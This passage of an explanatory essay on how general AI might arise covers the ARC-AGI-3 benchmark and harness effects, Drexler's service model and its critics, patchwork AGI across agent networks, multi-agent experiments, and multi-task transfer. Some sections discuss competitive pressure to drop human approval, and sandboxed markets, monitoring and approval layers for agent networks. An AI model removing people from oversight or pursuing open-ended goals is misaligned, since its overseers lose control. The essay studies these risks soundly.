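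### Unfamiliar games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, launched a test of this ability in March 2026 and describes its design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The test consists of original games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the shapes represent or how to win. Later levels combine rules that the player discovered in earlier ones.

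The designers excluded words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players need to know only very basic things, such as that objects persist and can collide. They also tried to make every game different from the others, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined. The 25 public games are for demonstration, and the 110 private games used for testing are harder and mostly rely on different rules.

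The score for each level is

(h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI took. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25 per cent and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and there is a limit to the extra credit for beating the baseline. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an AI can think for as long as it likes between them.

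In terms of Chollet's formula, the score is a fairly direct measure of how much experience a system needs, but it doesn't measure prior knowledge. The foundation tries to control for that by keeping the test games secret. Secrecy had not been enough for its earlier tests of static puzzles. When Google's Gemini 3 worked on those, its reasoning used the puzzles' number codes for colours, although the prompt had not mentioned them. The foundation concluded that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material.

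To set the human baseline, the foundation recorded 486 members of the public playing 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. The baseline for a level is roughly the median among only the people who completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

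The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Some of the early gap may have come from difficulty with spatial reasoning. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes an attempt to recreate five of the public games as short pieces of text instead of grids. In the text versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than models. The comparison is rough, because some of the puzzles depend on space and the text versions were not exact copies.

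The foundation also found a clear case of engineers supplying the intelligence. It had researchers study three of the public games and build harnesses around existing models, then tried those harnesses on the rest. In a version of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent. In another game, the model scored 0 with or without the harness. The researchers' strategies helped where they happened to fit but didn't give the model a general ability to learn games. For this reason, the official leaderboard excludes harnesses made for the test.

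### The same network with two kinds of memory

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on private games with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another, the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the two harnesses differ. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations (compaction).

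The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results allow a comparison at the same setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises that the trained network was the same in every case. The gap must therefore come from how the harnesses used the network.

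OpenAI had already found a likely explanation in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the test. The official harness at that time threw away the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

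Astra's results fit this explanation. With the standard harness, more reasoning generally raised the score, although low effort did worse than none. With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort made almost no difference. A model that remembers its conclusions can reuse them instead of working out the game again on each turn, so it benefits less from thinking hard each time. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it also used about half as many tokens with the Provider Adapter.

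Memory probably accounts for most of the gap, but the Provider Adapter changed two things at once, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Harnesses can also differ in their tools, planning and number of calls to the model (*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, 2026), but ARC Prize describes only differences in how the two harnesses preserve and condense information.

Memory without a better network was not enough either. Even when GPT-5.6 Sol could keep its reasoning, it scored only 38.3 per cent on the easier public games, far below Astra's results on the private ones.

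There is a good case for counting the higher score. People remember their thoughts between moves, so a model that loses them has a disadvantage unrelated to how well it learns. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that a company offers to all its customers and did not develop for the test, but he rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the test's format. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and it now reports both scores.

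The Provider Adapter contains no strategies for the games and adds no specialists, so the engineer objection is weak here. But the result shows that a trained network may not be a complete learner by itself. Astra's weights stay fixed while it plays, so it has to store what it discovers about a game somewhere else.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

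Astra also built its own specialists in a separate harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human players had nothing similar. This is a small working example of a generalist, rather than engineers, building and extending a collection of specialists.

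### What a near-perfect score leaves open

Other models soon caught up. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra used a provider adapter to get its perfect score. Smaller models were far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 89 per cent of the puzzles in the first ARC test but scored only 2.82 per cent on the games, so a model can be good at static puzzles and still be poor at discovering rules by acting.

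Faisal also reports that the company Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56 per cent, using an open-source system that runs offline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes competition entries as purpose-built. Some of the credit for that score therefore belongs to the engineers who built the system for the competition, which wouldn't be the case with a general-purpose model.

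OpenAI declared the start of the "AGI era" based on Astra's score of 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was AGI. When it launched the test, it had warned that a near-maximum score would not prove that a system was AGI. The test's games have a narrow format, the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and every level has a definite goal. By contrast, the meeting planner on Nilsson's list has to deal with clients who change their minds, and may not find out for weeks whether a decision was good.

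## Groups of cooperating agents

A collection that builds its own specialists could handle tasks that nobody prepared for, but the builder seemed to need a very broad understanding. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that the builder could itself be a group of cooperating systems. He called the result Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). A service is a task, such as translating a book, that an AI system performs for a client using limited time and resources. One of the services is developing new services, and the range grows until it covers nearly everything people want done.

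### General intelligence as a set of services

Drexler starts from how developers make AI systems now. They work out what a client wants, suggest designs, train and test a system, monitor it in use and upgrade it. None of these jobs requires competence at everything, so developers can automate them one at a time. Once they have automated them all, the resulting services can together produce a new service whenever a client needs one. General intelligence would then be a property of the whole pool of services, not of any one machine. In a 2018 talk, Drexler said that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS) fills the role that "general" has in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI).

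The model separates learning from competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. A human brain does both, but software can split them because a trained network doesn't have to learn while it works. For example, a fleet of self-driving cars can send records of millions of miles to a central developer, which trains a better network and copies it to every car. The finished network would score low on Chollet's formula, even though the cars and the developer together have learned something.

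Drexler pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers part of the space like a tile, and a broader service is a larger tile. To match a task to a service, the system represents each as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how closely they agree. A common measure is

similarity = (q · k) / (|q| × |k|)

where q is the task's list and k is the service's. The top line multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. |q| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in q, and |k| is the same for k. Suppose the first number shows how much language a task involves and the second how much planning. Changing an itinerary to fit a Spanish letter might be (3, 4). A translator at (1, 0) scores 0.6, a planner at (0, 1) scores 0.8, and a service for travel correspondence at (1, 1) scores 0.99. Real embeddings contain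 tens to thousands of numbers, which the system learns.

A very large set of services can be searched quickly. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million embeddings in milliseconds. But a service that matches closely may still be unable to do the task, a weakness this search shares with any other router.

Some tasks are not covered by any existing service. Drexler suggests sending them to a system that has learned how to train new networks. The first use takes a lot of data and computing power because the network has to be trained, but the new service then joins the collection and can be reused. If this also fails, the task goes to research services that look for new designs and training methods. These services would delegate much of their work to narrower ones.

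Drexler describes in some detail how a collection might extend itself, but he says least about the last stage, which is the hardest. Some part of the system still has to judge whether each new service is good enough, and a map of tasks doesn't supply that judgement.

Specialised services can also have broad knowledge. Drexler gives the example of a translator that knows psychology, history, chemistry and engineering because this helps it translate books on those subjects. Its only task is translation, but its knowledge may be as broad as a generalist's. A collection of such services would be very different from a collection of AlphaZero networks, each trained to play a single game.

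Drexler points out that human organisations divide knowledge and labour, and so achieve things no individual could. Organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations have little to do with each other, so different people can learn them in parallel. The manager of a chemical plant needs some knowledge of all three, but not most of what the chemist or the accountant knows. Drexler argues that a single system doing all this work would have to reproduce the same divisions internally, where nobody could inspect them.

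### Whether separate services can compete

In *Comments on CAIS*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019) doubted that many tasks could be divided in this way. He used his own critique as an example. While writing it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. That impression drew on conversations, essays and background knowledge, and it kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

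Ngo accepts that a general system may have modules, but he objects to modules whose roles people have to specify or understand, because people don't know what the best internal structure is. He also warns against using the word "service" for any useful computation, since each lobe of the brain would then be a service and a person would be a collection of services.

People use mostly the same mental faculties for all their tasks, even where the tasks can be divided. Ngo concludes that if many services need the same faculties, putting these in one system would probably be more efficient, and that system could also learn new tasks quickly without retraining. This objection is stronger than the one about his essay because it applies even to tasks that are easy to separate. Answering a customer's complaint and summarising a contract, for example, both need a command of language and some understanding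 of people.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, based a similar objection on the history of machine learning. Engineers once built speech and vision systems in stages, with a hand-designed method for each. End-to-end training replaces the stages with one network that learns to produce the output directly from the input. In a post also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Shah (2019) argues that end-to-end training usually works better where it is possible. He expected services to come first, because structured systems need less computing power, but he expected integrated systems to overtake them later at most tasks.

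Drexler replied by email that the supposed advantage of an integrated agent comes from an "illusion of simplicity". A single system called "general intelligence" looks simple, but it has to do everything the services do and also coordinate those functions. This is a good argument against assuming that one system is simpler than many, but it doesn't address Shah's point about performance, because training can produce a complicated internal structure without anyone designing it.

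A reader of Shah's post described a middle course, in which services keep separate jobs but learn together. In the reader's example, a language service is used by other services, including a translator, a keyboard corrector and several text classifiers. Each of them could send its errors back to the language service, which would adjust its weights to suit them all. Shah broadly agreed, but noted that the numbers passing between the services would become harder for people to interpret. Drexler had counted clear communication between services as one of his model's main advantages.

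The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave an intuitive argument for services. He wrote that one human body can run, lift and fight, but engineers built cars, cranes and guns as separate machines. However, in *Book Review*, Alexander (2019) also doubted that services could handle tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. People approach such tasks with common sense, which comes from knowing something about thousands of subjects. Drexler agreed that these tasks would need a system that has a fairly complete model of the world and can learn as it works, but he still called such a system a service.

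If one service can reason across every subject and learn new ones, Drexler's model no longer shows that specialised systems are enough. Such a service would still be consistent with his main argument, that advanced AI need not be a single agent with its own long-term goals, as long as the service had no such goals.

Language models have since made this concession more important. In 2023 Drexler reviewed his report and acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas one general technology was now providing many different ones. He thought this considerably weakened, though not decisively, his argument that a single general system would be too complex to build. He also observed that generality makes specialisation easier, because a general model can be adapted to a narrow job through further training or instructions. He still expected practical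 systems to combine several models, with the most versatile interpreting what people want and coordinating the others.

Ngo's point about shared faculties has held up well, because the services companies sell today often use the same underlying model with different tools and instructions. But Drexler was right that such a model can be put to many limited uses without anyone having to treat it as a single agent in charge of them all.

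### Why tools may become agents

A tool AI gives information and leaves the action to a person, as a map application does when it suggests a route, while an agent AI takes the action itself. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that competition will favour agents because people in the process slow it down.

The reasoning uses Amdahl's law. If a person takes a share h of the total time and the AI's part becomes s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

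1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Suppose a trader and an AI each account for half the delay in a decision. Making the AI ten times as fast makes the whole process 1.8 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast AI could only double the speed of the process. Removing the trader would remove this limit. Gwern also gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they chose among its suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including trivial ones such as clicking on the wrong square.

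Gwern also argues that acting makes a system better at learning. An agent can choose which examples to study, how long to think about each one, when to consult a database and which experiment to run next. A system that is just given its data may spend much of its effort on examples it already understands. Gwern adds that an agent should be able to match any tool, because it can always choose to only answer questions, if it has enough experience to learn when acting is unhelpful.

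These arguments count strongly against relying on tools that need a person at every step, but they don't favour one system over many. A self-driving car is an agent with a limited job, and Drexler counts it as a service. A team of such agents can act quickly even if none of them is general. Breadth and agency are separate properties, since a thermostat acts with little understanding and Drexler's translator has a great deal of understanding but doesn't act.

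A collection of specialised services could still depend on one general system if an AI directed the services. Ngo expected companies to remove people from that role too, because a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategic advice only adds delay. The AI would then need broad knowledge of the world and plans lasting months to combine services for every kind of task. Drexler thought senior decision-makers would keep this power, because strategy moves slowly enough for them to choose among the options an AI offers. He agreed with Ngo that a system that merged the services and pursued an open-ended goal, such as maximising profit, would be dangerous.

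### The patchwork hypothesis

In December 2025, Tomašev and four colleagues at Google DeepMind suggested that AGI may first appear as a patchwork, a network of agents that are general together although none is general alone. This network might form without anyone planning it, as companies connect their agents for ordinary commercial reasons, whereas Drexler described services that people deliberately develop.

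The hypothesis begins with the uneven skills of AI models. In 2025 a model could answer doctoral-level science questions and then fail at something trivial. Agents differ further because their developers give them different tools, data and harnesses. A harness that forces an agent to follow the steps of a legal review may make the agent better at legal work and worse at everything else. Agents with such different strengths could make up for each other's weaknesses.

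Cooperating agents can do many tasks between them by delegating. An agent that can't do a task passes it to one that can, or divides it up, as in the example of the financial report. In a market, it might also buy the skill it lacks. No agent has to direct the whole network if each can find the others.

To cooperate, agents from different companies need a common way to communicate. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol already gives models a uniform way to use outside tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents find each other and exchange work. Tomašev and colleagues compare these two standards to connecting infrastructure, and think such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents' own skills.

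Cost drives the process. A company with a million invoices to sort has little reason to pay for the most capable model if a cheap specialist sorts them well enough. Even if the best models become much cheaper, a specialised one may still cost a little less. The pace depends on how hard it is to connect agents. The network stays sparse while each connection takes weeks of engineering. If connecting agents comes to take almost no work, the network could grow very quickly, and a better system for assigning tasks could suddenly make existing agents far more capable as a group.

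The patchwork could also include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow expert tasks or physical work. If people set the goals and coordinated the work, calling the patchwork AGI would be trivial, since human organisations can already do everything that humans can.

Some of the hypothesis's premises are already out of date. It relied partly on individual agents being unable to complete long tasks. In 2025 most models could not reliably do software work that would take a person three hours, but agents now often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. As individual agents become able to do more, fewer abilities are unique to networks. Cheap specialists may still do most of the work in an economy even if one generalist could do all of it, but in that case general ability would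 not have appeared first in the network.

Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that agents may be copies of one base model, because copies are less likely to pursue conflicting aims. But copies also have the same weights, and so the same underlying skills. They can work in parallel and have different tools, instructions and information, but this is a weak basis for saying that several limited minds have combined into a general one.

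### How to recognise a patchwork

A network of agents has no obvious launch date, so Tomašev and colleagues propose to recognise patchwork AGI by what the group can do. The group would qualify if it routinely solved tasks that none of its members could solve alone, over a wide enough range of subjects to count as general. The researchers suggest tracking the hardest tasks that any group of agents completes, how often new partnerships produce new abilities, and whether some agents form a stable core that exchanges a lot of information.

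A group of agents can do better than a single agent for reasons other than cooperation. For example, five agents might write a report that one agent could not finish. If every agent had an hour, the group may have succeeded only because it had five times as much working time. If one of the five could search the web and the single agent could not, the group's advantage may be access to a search engine. In a fair test, the single agent has every tool the group has and as much computing power as the whole group uses. Only the advantage the group still has under those conditions comes from cooperation.

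The breadth requirement also applies to groups, so a group isn't generally capable just because it outperforms its members at one task. Two people can carry a sofa that neither can lift alone. Similarly, a network might regularly beat its members at financial analysis and be no better than they are at anything else.

### Experiments with teams of agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They tested 180 combinations of model, task and team structure, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and keeping the tools, prompts and token budgets the same. In the first kind of team, the members worked independently and the system merged their results. In the second, a coordinator assigned and checked the work. In the third, the members talked directly to each other. The fourth combined a coordinator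 with direct conversation.

The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, where agents can examine revenue, costs and market conditions separately, a coordinated team raised the average score from about 35 to 63 per cent, a relative gain of 80.9 per cent. In web research, teams whose members talked to each other gained 9.2 per cent over a single agent, while teams with a coordinator gained almost nothing. On routine office tasks, coordinated teams performed only slightly differently from a single agent.

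In a planning test based on the video game *Minecraft*, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. The player has to craft objects from materials, and each step changes what is available for the next. When agents divide such a task, they have to use much of their limited computing budget to tell each other what has changed.

Teams also spread more errors than a single agent did, even when a coordinator checked their work. By the study's measure, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times as much as a single agent, because no one checked each member's work before it entered the result. A coordinator reduced this to 4.4 times.

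Teams also tended not to improve results once a single agent scored above roughly 45 per cent on a task. A strong agent leaves less room for improvement, while the overhead of coordination stays the same. If this pattern holds for newer models, teams will be worthwhile on fewer tasks as generalists improve. However, the threshold comes from a handful of tests on 2025 models, and people now give agents much larger jobs. Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents to build an operating system, a job that was probably too large for one continuous record.

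The members of each team in the main comparison ran the same language model, so the results are mostly evidence about dividing work among copies of a generalist. They give little support to the view that a collection of specialists can be generally intelligent. They do confirm that teams do best on tasks that can be broken into parts, and sharing a changing *Minecraft* inventory would probably be no easier for specialists than for copies.

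Computing power explains much of the success that companies report with teams of agents. In *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025), Anthropic described a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 that delegated work to subagents running Claude Sonnet 4. On an internal research test, the team outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2 per cent. But such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance on a related test of web browsing. Both models are generalists, though they differ in size and cost.

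*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) tested whether teams of language-model agents make good use of a member who knows more than the others. The agents discussed problems freely, without fixed roles. The teams consistently did worse than their own best member, by as much as 37.6 per cent, even when they knew who the expert was. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's answer and everyone else's, and larger teams compromised more. However, this tendency also reduced the influence of a single malicious member.

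This result is more relevant to collections of specialised systems, because the members differed in what they knew. It suggests that the other members have to defer to the specialist as well as identify it. Letting the expert decide would have beaten free discussion here, but that rule requires knowing in advance which expert to use for which subject.

### What human groups add

Human organisations are the best evidence that a group can do more than any of its members. A company can design, build and sell an airliner, which no individual could do. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups, including firms, are agents in their own right. Such a group has aims and beliefs, acts on them, and can hold a view that most of its members reject.

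Suppose a company has a rule to launch a product only if it is both safe and profitable. Three directors vote:

| | Is it safe? | Is it profitable? | Should we launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict the company's rule. The company can avoid this by voting only on the first two questions and working out the third from the results. It will then launch the product, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. List and Pettit proved that, in general, deciding connected questions like these by separate majority votes can't guarantee consistent answers. To act consistently, a group must sometimes reach conclusions that differ from its members' opinions.

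Tomašev and colleagues use List and Pettit's work to support the idea that limited agents might form a capable group agent. The comparison helps to show that a group can act as one system. It is less helpful on whether the group's members can be narrow, because the specialists in a firm all have general abilities. An accountant who has never designed a wing can still follow a meeting, notice that a colleague has misunderstood and learn a new procedure.

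Psychologists have also asked whether groups have a general level of ability. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues studied 699 people in groups of two to five. The groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and negotiated over limited resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and in the first of two studies a single statistical factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores. This factor, which the researchers called c for collective intelligence, also predicted how well groups played draughts against a computer.

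The correlation between c and the members' average intelligence was only 0.15, which corresponds to about 2 per cent of the variation. A group's c was more closely related to how well its members read other people's emotions from photographs of their eyes, and it was lower in groups where a few people dominated the conversation.

Later studies had different results. Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, tested 312 people in three studies and found that the members' own intelligence accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Taking turns made no reliable difference. Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed data from earlier studies and found only weak support for any general factor.

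The largest analysis supports the original claim. In *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (2021), Riedl, Kim and colleagues combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups. They found strong evidence for a general factor, c, and concluded that how members collaborated predicted it better than their individual skill did. Two of the original researchers, Woolley and Malone, co-wrote the paper, so it was not an independent check, but the amount of data makes it hard to dismiss c as an accident of one experiment.

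It is reasonable to think that groups differ in general ability and that collaboration contributes to it, but how much it contributes is uncertain. The parallel with AI is again limited, because every participant in these studies could attempt every task. A collection of true specialists would be more like a group in which one member can only do puzzles and another can only negotiate, and nobody has measured c in such groups.

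### Testing agents one at a time

If general ability can appear in a network of agents, testing each agent separately may miss it. Tomašev and colleagues point out that most safety methods assume a single system, whose developer can measure its abilities and add safeguards before release. In a network, each developer might find that its own agent is harmless while nobody tests the combination. Responsibility would also be hard to assign, because many agents would have contributed a little to any harm.

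The directors' vote is a simple example of how this could happen. An inspector who questioned the directors one by one would find two against the launch and might expect the company not to go ahead. The inspector would also have to examine the procedure that combines their answers, because the decision depends on it.

Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose to run agents in controlled markets, with four layers of protection: the market's own rules and incentives, safety requirements for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and regulation. In the strictest version, agents have no direct access to the open internet or real financial systems, and a person approves any output that would affect the outside world. Gwern's argument about speed applies here, because a company whose agents wait for approval will lose business to one whose agents don't. So the scheme would need rules that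 bind both companies.

Drexler had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a similar design. He considered separate services safer than one agent because people can test each component, limit the information it receives and use other services to look for its mistakes. But Drexler has in mind engineers who choose the parts and connections, while a patchwork may have no designer. Tomašev and colleagues accept that developers who deliberately build a modular system could include safeguards from the start.

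Someone else could reassemble even a designed set of services. In the discussion under Shah's post, the researcher Wei Dai asked why a person couldn't simply connect a planning service to one that carries out plans, and give both access to the internet. Shah replied that the result would differ from a single agent trained to pursue one goal, because its aim would depend on what the user asked for and others could inspect its plans. These differences offer some protection when the user is careful, but very little against a user who wants to do harm.

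The experiments give reasons to doubt that a dangerous general ability would emerge unnoticed from a group of weak agents. Teams often did worse than a single agent with the same resources, and they used their experts poorly even when they knew which members were the experts. When large teams succeed, a capable generalist usually directs them, and a developer can test that generalist with the tools and subagents it would have when deployed. This would catch many abilities that a test of the model alone would miss.

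Testing combinations of agents would not catch everything, because a developer can't try its agent with every other company's. The experiments also involved small teams over short periods, whereas the hypothesis concerns very large networks with lasting connections. Testing likely combinations, especially those that give a strong coordinator access to unusual tools, is still worth the expense, whether or not AGI first appears as a patchwork.

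## What one network gains and loses by learning many tasks

Most of those experiments used teams made up of copies of a generalist, so they show little about what a generalist has that a collection of specialists would lack. The biggest difference is transfer, which can help or harm a network that learns many tasks but doesn't occur between specialists trained separately.

### How tasks help and hinder each other

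Training reduces a loss, which is a number that is high when the network does badly. To train one network on several tasks, developers usually add up the losses:

L(θ) = a₁L₁(θ) + a₂L₂(θ) + …

Here θ is the network's weights, which all the tasks share. L₁ is the loss on the first task, and a₁ is how much that task counts. For each task, training computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives how fast the task's loss rises as that weight increases. It then multiplies each gradient by its task's a, adds the results, and moves the weights a little in the direction opposite to the total.

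Suppose a network has only two weights and the gradient for task A is (2, 1). If training subtracts 0.01 times this gradient from the weights, A's loss falls by about 0.01 × (2 × 2 + 1 × 1), or 0.05. If task B's gradient is (1, 2), the same step lowers B's loss by about 0.01 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 2), or 0.04, without any training on B. But if B's gradient is (−3, 1), the step raises B's loss by about 0.05.

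| B's gradient | The network practises | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | A only | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| (1, 2) | A and B | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| (−3, 1) | A only | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| (−3, 1) | B only | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| (−3, 1) | A and B | 0 | −0.05 |

Training on both tasks helps the network learn each one faster when their gradients point in similar directions. If the gradients conflict, training on both halves the progress on B and cancels the progress on A. Performance on A would get worse if B counted twice as much as A.

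A real network can have billions of weights, so the gradients of two tasks may agree for some weights and conflict for others. A larger network also has more room to handle conflicting tasks separately. This may partly explain why Reed and colleagues found that larger versions of Gato did much better after the same amount of training.

Developers have to decide how much each task should count. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about proteins and, with a second network attached, to predict their shapes. They multiplied the loss for shapes by 28.9 to bring its gradients to the same scale as those of the other losses. Gato's developers controlled the balance through their choice of training examples, about 85 per cent of which came from games, robots and other control tasks, and the rest from text and images.

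### Forgetting

Interference can be worse when a network learns tasks one after another. In the example with conflicting gradients, suppose the network trains on A and then switches to B. Each step on B adds about 0.05 to A's loss, and there is no more training on A to bring it back down. A network can lose most of an earlier skill this way, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. AlphaZero avoids the problem by using separate networks.

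The usual way to stop a network forgetting old tasks is to keep mixing examples of them into its training, but this doesn't always work completely. Calpha started from Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model with about nine billion weights. A quarter of Calpha's language training was general text and reasoning problems, and the rest was about proteins. Even so, its accuracy on 350 general exam questions fell from 77.4 to 70.3 per cent.

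Four of Calpha's eight researchers had earlier got the opposite result with the same language model. In *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained it on questions about 1,000 proteins, such as whether two parts of a folded protein touch. It then improved on all ten benchmarks they tested, which included spatial puzzles, networks of connected points, chemistry and general reasoning. Its average score rose from 45.1 to 48.3 per cent.

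Controls suggest that the protein structures were responsible for most of this gain. The model's average fell by 0.3 points when the researchers gave it the same questions with answers taken from other proteins, and rose by 0.9 when the answers came from a random arrangement of points in space. Similar training did nothing for Google's Gemma model.

The two projects changed the language model to very different degrees. For Calpha, the researchers adjusted all nine billion weights over two billion tokens of training. In the earlier project, they left the original weights alone and trained about 43 million additional ones for 375 steps, which gave the model less opportunity to lose what it knew. This probably explains the different results, although the tests also differed. Still, the results show that learning the same subject can help or harm a model's other abilities, depending on how the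 model learns it.

Forgetting is a good practical reason to keep specialists separate. An update to a generalist might damage any of its abilities, so the developer has to test them all again. The owner of a collection can replace the translation program without affecting the chess program.

### Gato and the pooled robots

To teach Gato its control tasks, Reed and colleagues trained a separate program, or used an existing one, for each game or simulated robot, then trained Gato to imitate recordings of these specialists. The specialists usually performed better than Gato. Gato reached the average human score in 23 Atari games, while a network of the same design and size trained only on Atari reached it in 44. The researchers thought a larger Gato might do better, but they had kept it small enough to control a real robot without delay.

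They also tested whether Gato's breadth helped it learn something new. They trained smaller versions of it without data from four tasks, then gave each version a limited number of demonstrations. For two of the tasks, swinging up a pole and assembling parts in simulation, the version trained on all the other data learned best. In an apple-collecting task in a 3D world, training on images and text helped, but practice in other environments added nothing to practice in similar worlds. For the Atari game *Boxing*, a network with no earlier training seemed to learn best. The researchers suspected that the game looked too different from everything else.

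Training on text and images alone did not help with the pole task and made the assembly task harder to learn. So the same training can produce positive transfer for one task and negative transfer for another.

The largest benefit appeared in a test with a real robot arm. In Gato's training data, the arm always stacked a red block on a blue one. The researchers recorded 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took less than three hours, and trained Gato on them. Gato then succeeded 60 per cent of the time, whereas a network trained only on the new demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. Gato also received simulated demonstrations of the new task, which may explain some of the difference.

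A much larger project tested transfer between robots. Engineers had usually trained a separate model for every application and every robot. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) pooled more than a million recordings from 60 datasets, covering 22 kinds of robot. To train one network on different arms, the researchers described each movement with seven numbers for the gripper's position, rotation and opening. The same seven numbers could still move two robots in quite different ways.

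Networks trained on data from nine robot arms could control a robot better than networks trained only on that robot's data. A laboratory with few recordings of its own can benefit from recordings of other laboratories' robots. Training a separate model for each robot leaves this information unused.

Later generalist agents came closer than Gato to matching specialised systems. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* describes a 2024 agent that controlled robot arms, navigated, played video games and operated computer interfaces, and that matched or outperformed some of the systems built specially for those tasks.

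### Why predicting text produces breadth

Gato's developers had to assemble its 604 tasks, whereas the developers of a language model only have to specify one, predicting the next token, because the training text already covers many subjects. The loss is an average over tokens from recipes, court judgments, physics textbooks and arguments about football. It is therefore a weighted sum of the losses on each subject, with weights roughly proportional to the amount of text about it.

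Some knowledge of Spanish helps a language model predict the last word of "The Spanish for 'closed' is *cerrado*", and some arithmetic helps with "Three boxes of twelve eggs make thirty-six". Training the model to predict text therefore rewards learning both, whereas nothing in AlphaZero's loss rewards learning Spanish.

This effect was already clear in 2020, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. According to Gwern's *scaling hypothesis*, it could do arithmetic, translate into English, unscramble anagrams and complete analogies after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without special training for any of them. The novelist Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), contrasts language models with landmark systems such as AlphaGo and the protein program AlphaFold. In Sloan's view, all of them were trained for a purpose, but only the language models' training turned out to give them abilities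 in almost every area.

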